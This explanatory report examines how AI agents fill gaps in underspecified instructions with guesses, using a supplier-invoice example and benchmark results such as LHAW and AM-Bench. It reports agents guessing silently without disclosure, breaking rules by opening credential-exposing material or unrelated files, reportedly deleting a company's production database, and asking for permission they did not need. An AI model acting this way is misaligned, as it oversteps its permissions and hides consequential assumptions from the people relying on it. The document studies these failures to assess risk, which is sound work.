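# How errors compound when AI agents fill gaps in their instructions with guesses

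## What an agent does when its instructions leave something out

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The tools might be a web browser, a command line, a mailbox or a company's accounting system. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context (the text the model works from), runs the tools and manages the steps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that write and operate software. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes again until the turn is over. Depending on the settings, a person confirms every action, only the riskier ones, or none.

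People give agents tasks in ordinary language and often leave things out. An instruction gap is something the task depends on that the instruction omits or leaves open. The agent often fills the gap with a guess, which is a value or interpretation it adopts without confirming it, whether or not it discloses this. If the guess is wrong, later steps, later tasks, other agents and other people may still rely on it or repeat it. Compounding is the growth in total harm that results.

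Suppose a finance manager gives an agent access to her company's accounting system and bank account, and writes, "Pay the approved supplier invoices that are due this week." Some of the suppliers have issued credit notes, documents that reduce what the company owes, for instance because it returned goods. Nobody has told the agent whether to deduct credit notes before paying. The manager would want them deducted, but the agent pays every invoice in full.

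The gap about credit notes is a case of missing information, where the instructions lack a needed detail. The manager's sentence is also ambiguous, meaning it can be read in several ways, because "due this week" may or may not include an unpaid invoice that was due last week. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, separates these two kinds of gap and includes versions of every task with each.

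How an agent handles a gap in its instructions depends on its harness as well as its model. Some authors, including Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent for this reason. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* likewise says that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools, memory or execution loops. The harness also determines whether the agent can ask the user questions during a task. When Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, the rate at which agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. So a company that has seen a model ask sensible questions in one product has only weak grounds for expecting it to do so in another.

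### Why the instruction is never complete

The finance manager may have left out credit notes for any of three ordinary reasons, only the last of which is really a choice. She may not have thought of them. She may have assumed that the agent would notice them, as anyone in her department would. Or she may have known that the point was open and not wanted to spend the morning writing detailed payment rules.

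Not knowing what the agent lacks is probably the hardest of these to fix, because the person who could supply the detail has no reason to think of it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing details from well-specified tasks, note that in company work users may not know which details are necessary. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, saw something similar with deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent, picked out those in which the researcher reworded the question after reading an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last wording contained information that the first had lacked. The sample covers only three people and only the questions they came back to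 rephrase, so it doesn't show what share of all requests lack information. But it does suggest that people tend to notice what they failed to say when they read an unsatisfactory answer. Someone who asked for a research report can then try again, but the finance manager may notice only after the money has left the bank.

Even a user who could foresee every detail would leave some out, because writing them all down takes more effort than it is worth. Past a certain point, writing the instruction is most of the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of users' complaints about delegated work, describes such omissions as unavoidable. Anyone who delegates a task in a few high-level sentences also delegates considerable discretion over how to do it.

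Economists know this problem from contracts. A contract is incomplete when it does not settle what the parties should do in every circumstance that could arise. Practically all contracts are incomplete, for much the same reasons as the manager's instruction, but they still work because courts read in terms that neither side wrote down and custom settles most questions before anyone thinks of going to court. Employment relies heavily on both. A new accounts clerk given the manager's one-line instruction would probably look for credit notes, because accounts departments generally do, or ask a colleague, and nobody would say she had exceeded her instructions.

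An agent may lack those shared norms, even though a model trained on enormous amounts of text has presumably learned a good deal about bookkeeping and might well state the usual rule on credit notes if asked. It is more likely to lack knowledge of this particular company's practice, and any prompt to apply the general rule when paying. In a study that offers some evidence of how agents fill such gaps, Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and found that the agents' search queries drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. A norm learned in training may be reasonable in general but wrong for the person who asked.

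### Four ways to deal with a gap

At a gap the agent has four options:

- Look the answer up. The company's written procedures might cover credit notes, or last month's payments might show how the department treated them.
- Ask. A clarifying question is a request by the agent to the user for missing information or permission before it acts.
- Guess and say so: pay in full, and tell the manager that it deducted no credit notes.
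- Guess silently: pay in full, and report that the invoices are paid.

(An agent can also stop without asking anything. Ji and colleagues record refusals and postponements separately from clarifying questions. Stopping avoids the wrong payment but leaves the gap where it was.)

The boundaries between these options are not always clear. Looking something up helps only if the agent finds the right source, and Huang and colleagues deliberately give their agents distractor tools that lead to other sources. If an agent relies on last month's payments and last month was an exception, it has still guessed, even though it can cite a source. An agent that checks its own arithmetic before paying has not asked anyone a question, and Huang and colleagues exclude such self-checks when they count clarification requests.

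Silent guesses make risk harder to assess because an observer can't tell whether the agent noticed the gap and went ahead without mentioning it, or never noticed it. Wen and colleagues found that their research agents had trouble recognising when a question lacked something critical, and often carried on without asking even when they did recognise it. Vague wording may make this problem worse than omission does. Pu and colleagues observed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas agents had a better chance of noticing that a detail was missing when it was deleted entirely.

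Stating a guess is better than making it silently, but how much better depends on when the agent states it. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier generation of models, instructed the agent not to ask the human to confirm assumptions. The agent was to pick the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it after finishing, because it could always adjust later. This is sensible advice for a draft or for code in a test environment. But if the agent guesses wrong about the amount of a bank transfer, the human learns of the overpayment only after the money has been sent.

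OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, gives different advice about when an agent should ask. It offers developers prompts that tell the agent to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. The agent should stop to ask only when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it cannot continue, when a decision properly belongs to the user, or before an irreversible or destructive action. The guide also describes how the agent can send a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. The invoice agent could then pay the suppliers that have no credit notes while it waits to hear about the others.

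It is unclear, though, how an agent with these prompts would handle the invoices. A transfer is hard to reverse, which is a reason to stop. But the manager has explicitly authorised the payments, and the same prompts include an instruction not to hand routine decisions back to the user. Paying an approved invoice at its face value looks routine. The rule about irreversible actions protects the company only if the credit notes enter the model's context before the agent pays.

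Guessing is not a defect in itself. Most guesses concern minor details, such as the order in which to process invoices or the wording of a payment reference, and nobody wants to be asked about them. Many of the more important guesses are also right. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks, ran agents on each task several times, and labelled a gap "benign" if the agent inferred what was missing and succeeded in every trial. Asking questions also has drawbacks, which the same team lists as the interruption, the delay, and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that keeps asking. Mittal and colleagues found both kinds of complaint in Reddit posts, where users objected to agents that asked for permission they plainly did not need and to agents that took consequential steps without asking. An agent that never guessed would have to ask the user for every missing detail, which would defeat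 most of the purpose of delegating.

### Wrong guesses, slips and disobedience

The assessment should separate these guesses from other errors, such as slips and disobedience. A slip is a random mistake in a single step, such as copying an amount with two digits swapped or skipping a line in the list of invoices. Disobedience means breaking a clear instruction. If the manager had written "deduct credit notes first" and the agent had still paid in full, that would be disobedience, even though the bank statement would look the same as when the instruction was missing.

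Wrong guesses, slips and disobedience need different remedies. A longer instruction fixes a wrong guess but does little to prevent slips, while disobedience calls for a limit on what the agent can do, because the instructions already covered the case. If the company ran the same payment job ten times, a slip might occur once, in an unpredictable place. A wrong guess would tend to recur, because the same model would be filling the same gap. It might not recur every time, since models vary from run to run, and Pu and colleagues needed a separate class for gaps where repeated trials ended in different outcomes. A slip also tends to leave a mismatch that some check can find, such as a total that does not add up. After a wrong guess, the books may still agree with each other, because every figure follows from the same mistaken rule.

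Published figures do not always reflect these distinctions. Mittal and colleagues do distinguish breaches of an explicit instruction (863 of 6,623 reported failures) from failures to ask before a consequential step (276). These are counts of what people post about, and they did not correlate with how often the team's survey participants had experienced each failure. Huang and colleagues score a run on completion, which is whether the agent finished the task, and compliance, which is whether it kept the rules that applied. Their compliance check includes rules that the instruction never disclosed. In those conditions, much of a low compliance score may come from agents guessing wrongly about what they were allowed to do, so the score is not evidence of disobedience.

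Wang and colleagues apply terms from the engineering of dependable systems to agents. A fault is a candidate cause of an error. An error is something in the state of the system that is not as it should be. A failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. In the invoice example, the fault is the agent's unconfirmed guess that it should pay in full. One could equally start from the gap in the instruction, and Wang and colleagues do blame the instruction where the agent could not have known better. The error is the payment list with amounts that are too high, and the failure occurs when the bank sends the money. The origin is the step at which the wrong guess first enters the agent's work, which here is when the agent fills in the amounts.

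The distinction between an error and a failure is useful because some time usually passes between them. If a colleague corrects the list before the bank acts, there was a fault and an error but no overpayment. If nobody does, the wrong amounts stay in the accounting system, where they look like any other amounts and the next person or program to read them can use them.

### Three routes of compounding

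A wrong guess can spread through a single task, as the agent enters the full payments in the ledger, sends suppliers confirmations with the wrong amounts and bases a cash forecast on the remaining balance. It can also spread to later tasks and other agents. The agent may save a note that this company pays invoices in full and follow it the next week, or a second agent that reconciles supplier accounts may take the payments as correct. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of sequence in general terms: a false assumption stays in memory, another agent reuses it, and an action finally changes an outside system in a way that restoring a backup cannot undo. The mistake can also affect users and organisations that depend on the one where it happened, as when an agent reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. Even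 unconnected companies can have the same problem if they give agents built on the same model much the same one-line instruction, because those agents may fill the gap in the same way. Errors that tend to occur together like this are called correlated errors, and a company that corrects its own payment list does nothing to fix them elsewhere.

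## List the gaps that could change the outcome

The assessment starts with a list of the gaps in the instruction, made before the agent does any work. The list is usually easier to make by going through a past job that a person did well and asking how they knew what to do at each decision. Rereading the instruction works poorly because the text doesn't show what is missing. The finance manager, for example, could go through last month's payment list with her accounts clerk. Each time the clerk relied on something that isn't in the one-line instruction, the manager has found a gap.

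Pu and colleagues at Scale AI automated a version of this in LHAW. They gave a language model a complete task description, in some cases with a record of a successful run and the checks for grading it, and the model marked each detail whose removal could make the task fail. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed requirements that a prompt might omit, drawing on other developers' prompts, brainstorming about how an output could go wrong, and faults in actual outputs. A language model proposed the requirements, and three people picked out those they considered important. Faults in actual outputs are probably the most useful source for the manager, because they can reveal a gap that she and the clerk would both have missed.

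### Four kinds of gap

Pu and colleagues sort missing details into four kinds. Each has an equivalent in the invoice instruction:

- Goal: what the agent should produce, and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open who will read it and how long it should be. The manager has not told the agent whether to send suppliers a confirmation after paying them.
- Constraint: the rules, limits and methods to follow. "List top customers" could mean top by revenue or by number of orders. The question of credit notes belongs here, since what is missing is a rule for calculating each payment.
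- Input: where the data comes from. "Use the latest dataset" does not identify a file. If a supplier's invoice shows a different bank account from the supplier's record, the agent has to choose between them.
- Context: background knowledge, such as jargon and business rules. "Send the report to the team" makes sense only to someone who knows which team. At the manager's company, "approved" might mean one signature or two.

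The four kinds of gap overlap. The treatment of credit notes could be called a business rule and listed under context, and Huang and colleagues use only three kinds, counting inputs as context. For a risk assessment, it hardly matters which kind a gap is listed under, as long as it is on the list. Pu and colleagues derived their four kinds from what was missing when agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks, so going through all four is a good way to remember gaps but doesn't guarantee a complete list.

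### Rank the gaps before testing them

Writing the answers into the instruction works for a few gaps, but Yang and colleagues found that models followed each stated requirement less reliably as the number of requirements grew, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long instructions better. The manager still has limited time, though, so she can test only a limited number of gaps.

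Pu and colleagues rank gaps with a simple formula:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality is how much damage a wrong value would do to the task. It is 1 if the task would fail, 0.5 if the result would be partly right, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is how likely the agent is to get the right value without being told. It is 1 if the value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could discover it by looking around, and 0 if somebody has to supply it. A gap therefore ranks high only if a wrong guess would matter and the agent is unlikely to guess right.

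The manager might score five of her gaps like this:

| Gap | Kind | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the agent deduct credit notes before paying? | Constraint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which bank account is right if the invoice and the supplier's record differ? | Input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does "approved" mean one signature or two? | Context | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does "due this week" include unpaid invoices from last week? | Constraint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
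| Should suppliers get a confirmation? | Goal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

She gives credit notes a guessability of 0 because the written procedures don't mention them. A colleague might argue for 0.5 because the agent could work out the practice from past payments, and that would halve the priority. An invoice left over from last week scores only 0.5 for criticality because the supplier would still get its money, but late. A missing confirmation doesn't change any payment.

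Guessability is the harder score to set, because people are not good at predicting what a model will do by default. Yang and colleagues measured it for 60 requirements in three writing tasks. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather in travel advice. The study tested single responses rather than long agent tasks, but it gives some support to the manager's low score for the credit note rule, which is conditional because it applies only when a supplier has issued a credit note.

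The formula is too crude to measure risk. Each factor has only three possible scores, so the result can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and ties are common. It leaves out how often the situation arises and how much money is at stake, so a small overpayment gets the same criticality as a transfer to a fraudster's account. Pu and colleagues needed it only to choose which details to remove from their test tasks, and a language model supplied the scores. The manager can use it similarly, to decide which gaps to test first.

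### Test a gap by trial

A trial lets you observe the agent's guesses instead of relying on the guessability score. Pu and colleagues point out that their procedure also works on a company's internal workflows if someone can run and score the tasks. For the invoices, that requires a copy of the accounting system and a dummy bank connection.

1. Write the complete instruction, with every gap on the list filled, and check that the agent can do the job. If it fails even then, a later failure says little about the gap.
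2. Remove one detail, leave everything else as it was, and run the agent several times from the same starting state.
3. Compare the end state of each run with the correct one.

In LHAW, an end state is the list of checks that a run passed and failed. This can hide differences, since an agent that overpays a supplier and an agent that pays it nothing would both fail a check on the amount. The manager should record the amounts themselves. She should also look for changes that nobody asked for. Ji and colleagues do this by comparing the system before and after each run, using one list of the objects the agent should change and another of everything it should leave alone. This would expose an agent that made every payment correctly but also overwrote a supplier's bank details.

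Pu and colleagues then classify the gap by how many runs succeeded and how many different end states they produced:

| Class | Successful runs | Different end states |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Two or more |
| Divergent | Some | Two or more |
| Benign | All | One |
| Possible new task | None | One |

A "new task" arises when removing a detail leaves a valid instruction for a different job. If someone shortens "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users", the agent will return every user each time, and it would be odd to call this a failure. Pu and colleagues therefore discard a case if a language model judges that all the runs reached the same answer and that this answer completes the task as worded.

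### What happened when details went missing

Pu and colleagues used this procedure to make 285 variants, with details removed, of tasks from three existing sets. MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can choose and use the right tools across many connected services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but did not run Opus on the coding tasks. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the success rates are better evidence of how gaps affect agents than of how well current agents perform.

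Each model attempted each variant three times, and a variant counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Averaged over the models, the shares solved were:

| Task set | Variants | Complete instruction | Details removed | Details removed, agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

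Claude Opus 4.5's score on MCP-Atlas fell from 100% to 47% when its instructions were missing details, and recovered to 78% when it could ask a simulated user for them. These figures depend heavily on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks, so they don't show how much a typical omission would lower the score. They kept only tasks that Opus and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts, which is why Opus starts at 100%. They then picked 100 variants from 666 candidates so that half would be outcome-critical. The fall would have been smaller if more of the gaps had been benign.

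Comparisons within the set are more informative. The models solved 45% to 61% of MCP-Atlas variants with one detail missing and 35% to 44% with two missing. Opus fell from 61% to 39%. When it could ask the user questions, it solved 74% with one detail missing and 81% with two. The higher rate with two missing may be because the user had more to contribute, but the difference is small and the two groups contained different tasks. Success also followed the classes fairly closely. Opus solved 14% of the outcome-critical variants and 90% of the benign ones, and asking raised these rates to 70% and 100%.

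On MCP-Atlas, missing context did much less harm than the other kinds of gap. Opus still solved 92% of the variants with context removed, compared with 37% to 42% when goals, constraints or inputs were removed. But only about a dozen MCP-Atlas variants had context removed, and none of the TheAgentCompany variants did. That is too little evidence to conclude that companies can safely leave out context such as business rules that only insiders know.

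The same gap may stop one model but not another. On the coding variants labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. The manager therefore can't rely on somebody else's tests to classify a gap, and has to run the trial with the agent she plans to use.

The models also differed in how often they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%, though GPT-5.2 gained the least per question. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete instructions. Sonnet asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. A language model that reviewed the questions judged that they targeted the wrong details in 41% of the runs with questions, and in 58% of those that went on to fail. More planning didn't help much either. Pu and colleagues tried four prompting methods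 with GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. The method that made it plan explicitly produced questions most often, but with questions allowed, GPT-5.2 solved 37% of variants using that method and 40% using the simplest one.

#### Vague wording

The earlier observation that phrases like "the file" can mislead an agent more than silence comes from Pu and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany. The agent solved 30% of variants when they deleted details and 19% when they replaced the same kinds of detail with vague phrases. In one task, the instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code, became an instruction to use "a specific shade of blue". The agent is no more likely to find the right code than if the colour were missing, but the instruction now looks complete.

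Huang and colleagues found instead that missing details lowered success more than ambiguous ones did. The two results may be compatible, because Huang's ambiguous instructions could leave the right answer among several reasonable readings, whereas a vague phrase in LHAW replaces the answer. This gives the manager a reason to be wary of adding "handle credit notes appropriately". The phrase would take the place of the rule and might make the agent less likely to notice that the rule is missing.

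#### How busy the user is

In another test, Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants with three different descriptions of its user, 300 times with each. The "supervisor" was waiting to answer questions, and the agent was told not to guess. The "standard" user had other work but was available. The "busy executive" was not to be disturbed unless going ahead without asking would lead to a factual failure, and the agent was told to make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

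Sonnet's average score for partial progress was 39% without questions. It asked the supervisor 266 questions, which added 26 percentage points, the standard user 241, which added 24, and the executive 124, which added 17. Sonnet was sensible about which questions it dropped. It asked far more about outcome-critical gaps than benign ones, and each question to the executive added more progress on average. But a few sentences about the user's diary more than halved the number of questions and reduced the gain by about nine points. A trial therefore has to use the same standing instructions as the real job, including any line about not bothering people.

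#### Why real users may do worse

The simulated user was unusually helpful. It was a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) that had the complete instruction and a list of what was missing, so it could immediately and correctly answer any question about a removed detail. A real manager may be unavailable, or may never have decided how to treat credit notes. Pu and colleagues also told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Few real users would give these warnings, so agents in ordinary use may well ask fewer questions.

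The method creates gaps only in the prompt, not in the agent's environment, where a supplier record might be outdated or two records might contradict each other. An invoice agent would surely encounter both problems.

Counting a task as passed when one run in three succeeds is also generous. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each independent run, it will succeed at least once in three runs 87.5% of the time, but in all three only 12.5% of the time. The generous count is tolerable for measuring what a model can do, but the manager will run the payment job once and the bank will act on the result. She would do better to count every run, or to use the stricter measure that Pu and colleagues also define in the notes to their code, which requires every run to succeed.

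### Agreement between runs is not enough

Comparing runs only with each other is attractive because nobody has to work out the correct answer. If the agent pays the same amounts every time, the manager may think her instruction was clear enough.

Some evidence supports this intuition. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. When three runs of the same model agreed, the answer was right 87% to 88% of the time for three of the models, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was right only 73% of the time, barely better than a single run of that model.

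But those documents contained the answers. When an instruction leaves out a detail, only the manager may know the right answer, and in that case agreement shows only that the model has a strong default. Even with the documents available, models behaved consistently but answered wrongly on between 5.5% and 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 21 of 94 questions, where most runs were wrong and the same answer dominated.

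The problem looks worse for coding. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gave four models 50 repair tasks each and ran every task five times. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a repair in all five runs and every repair failed the tests. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7 tasks. Failed repairs for the same task also resembled each other far more than repairs for different tasks did. In one case, the right repair was to remove an automatic data conversion from an astronomy program. Claude misread the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning, spent 30 to 50 steps on it in each run, and failed all five times. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. These tasks had no details deliberately removed, so they are evidence about repeated misreadings in general rather than instruction gaps in particular. They also come from one simple harness and one programming language.

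Variation between runs is still worth recording. In the simulated service tasks of *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 on a measure of consistency, while pairs of failed runs scored 0.40. Differences between runs are therefore a reason to look more closely, though agreement is not a reason to stop looking.

The filter for "new tasks" in LHAW has this difficulty. Suppose the invoice agent pays in full in every trial. No run succeeds and all of them reach the same end state, so the case goes to the judge. The judge is given only the shortened instruction and the agent's final responses, and is told to assume nothing beyond the wording. It would quite likely accept this as a valid new task, because the manager asked for the approved invoices to be paid and the agent paid them. The most important gap on the manager's list would then disappear. Discarding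 such cases makes sense for a benchmark, since it would be unfair to mark an agent down for following the instruction as written. In a risk assessment they belong at the top of the list, because the company will get the same wrong payment every week, with no variation to warn anyone.

The manager therefore needs a correct payment list to compare against, which she or the clerk should write before seeing what the agent does. If nobody knows the right answer, she can find out whether the gap matters by running the job once with an instruction to deduct credit notes, once with an instruction to pay in full, and several times with neither. If the two instructions lead to different payments, the gap affects the outcome, and the runs with neither show which rule the agent follows by default. She still has to decide which rule is right.

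Three runs, the number Pu and colleagues used, can also make a gap look safer than it is. If the agent guesses right 80% of the time, all three runs will succeed in about half of such tests (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the manager will class the gap as benign. The chance of this falls to about 11% with ten runs and about 1% with twenty. Mehta reaches a similar conclusion using a general statistical bound on how far the observed agreement can be from the agent's true tendency. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.78 for three runs, which is too wide to be useful, and 0.30 for twenty. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. If one run leaves its payments in the test ledger, the next may copy them, so the manager has to restore the accounts between runs.

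A benign result can also change when the model does. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim when nobody had asked it to. If the supplier of the invoice agent switches to a new model, the manager should run the trials again, including those for gaps that the old model filled correctly.

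## Measure how often the agent guesses and how often it is wrong

For each gap on her list, the manager needs two rates from the trials. The guess rate is the share of runs in which the agent fills the gap without asking her or finding the answer. The wrong rate is the share of those guesses that turn out to be wrong. Multiplying them gives the chance that a run contains a wrong guess about that gap:

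chance of a wrong guess = guess rate × wrong rate

Suppose the invoice agent guesses in 80% of runs at each of the five gaps, and 10% of its guesses are wrong. The chance of a wrong guess at each gap is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the expected number of wrong guesses per run is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. If wrong guesses at different gaps are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%.

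The expected number of wrong guesses per run is 0.4 whether or not the gaps are independent, but the 34% chance of at least one wrong guess assumes independence. If one misunderstanding caused all five wrong guesses, they would occur together in 8% of runs and never separately. If two wrong guesses never occurred in the same run, 40% of runs would contain one.

For simplicity, this calculation uses the same rates for all five gaps, but the rates would really differ between gaps. Credit notes, the gap she ranked highest, are probably the worst of the five. If half the agent's guesses about credit notes were wrong, the expected number of wrong guesses would rise from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of at least one wrong guess would rise to 57%.

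The manager should count only runs in which the gap comes up. The agent can't treat credit notes wrongly in a week that has none, so including such weeks would make it look safer than it is. She should also use the same runs to measure how often the agent guesses and how often it is wrong. An agent that asks when it is unsure is left with the easier guesses, so its guesses would probably be wrong more often if it could no longer ask.

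The manager has to run the trials and watch what the agent does with the invoices, not just ask it whether the instruction is clear. Su and Cardie found that models often flag an ambiguity when someone asks about it but answer directly when nobody does, according to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026).

Even twenty runs may be too few to measure a low rate of wrong guesses. If each run has an 8% chance of a wrong guess, about 19% of twenty-run trials would contain none (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19). It would take 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

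### Finished work that breaks a rule

Published benchmarks show which gaps agents tend to guess at and what goes wrong when they do, but they can't supply the manager's two rates. AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, covers the most combinations of model and harness. Its 48 tasks include reporting on sales, filtering bank transactions and setting permissions on a shared directory. The team adapted 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses.

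Each task comes in seven versions, which the team calls conditions. One is complete, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to do with it.

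Huang and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran every combination three times on every version of every task, with a limit of five minutes per run, which makes 20,160 runs. The averages were:

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
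| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Goal gaps lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, and context gaps lowered it by 51.3. A user would probably notice many of these failures because the work she requested isn't there. Constraint gaps lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, agents finished the task slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

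The output alone may not show this. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote reports on a website's access logs, six times from the complete request and six from the version with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken a rule. Similarly, the manager could check that every supplier got the amount on its invoice and still not learn that the agent had opened the payroll file while paying them. She has to check the record of its actions as well as the payments.

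### Whether an unstated rule should count

An agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it, so the 4.7% compliance figure is less damning than it looks. One of the tasks is to find three times for a meeting with a customer. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with a missing constraint removes both the prohibition and the warning, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this suggestion will open the packet and fail.

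None of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint counted as a success, but this result reflects how the team wrote the tasks at least as much as how the agents behaved.

Still, leaking a password or overpaying a supplier does the same harm whether or not the agent knew the rule. The manager should therefore count every broken rule when she estimates losses, but leave out the rules the agent had no way of knowing when she judges the agent. If the agent broke a rule that wasn't stated, writing it down is likely to help more than buying a different agent, because agents in AM-Bench kept the rules in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them.

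The versions with an ambiguous constraint are better evidence about an agent's judgement. In the meeting task, the ambiguous instructions still forbid retrieving clearly secret material and tell the agent to decide whether the profile is needed, but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of the final submission, so the agent has some reason to hesitate. Yet across all the tasks, agents kept the rules in fewer than half of the runs with an ambiguous constraint and asked a question in only 5.8% of them.

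### How rarely agents ask

Agents in AM-Bench asked most often when the goal was missing, in 31.8% of runs, and least often when a constraint was missing, in 4.9%. This is probably because an agent that doesn't know what to produce is stuck, while one that doesn't know a rule can still finish the task. The manager is therefore asked least often about missing constraints, which are also the gaps she is least likely to spot in the results.

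The agent did not guess in all of the remaining runs. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with a missing goal. In 112 of them, the agent left the task unfinished without breaking a rule. It asked a question in only 55 of those and neither finished nor asked in the other 57. Subtracting the share of runs with a question from 100% therefore gives only an upper limit on the guess rate.

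The earlier finding that asking varied more between harnesses than between models depends heavily on one harness, NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with gaps, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, the models differed more than the harnesses did. The effect of the harness also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). So the manager can't work out a guess rate from separate figures for the model and the harness, and has to measure the two together.

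Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked, they replaced the outcome with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. On this estimate, the share of runs with both completion and compliance rises from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, where so few agents asked. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the user's answer supplies everything the agent lacked and doesn't count any rule the agent broke before it asked.

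More recent models ask clarifying questions only slightly more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. On tasks where the user wanted information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked one in more than 5% of cases. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked in total were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were about neither.

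Even when an agent asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. This was partly because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. If the invoice agent asked a question in 20% of runs but only a quarter of its questions were about credit notes, it would ask about them in only 5% of runs.

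Training can change how often an agent asks. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. It correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all the instructions, which means it also asked about some clear ones. When the manager runs the complete instruction in her trial, she should therefore note any unnecessary questions.

### Acting on the wrong thing, or on too much

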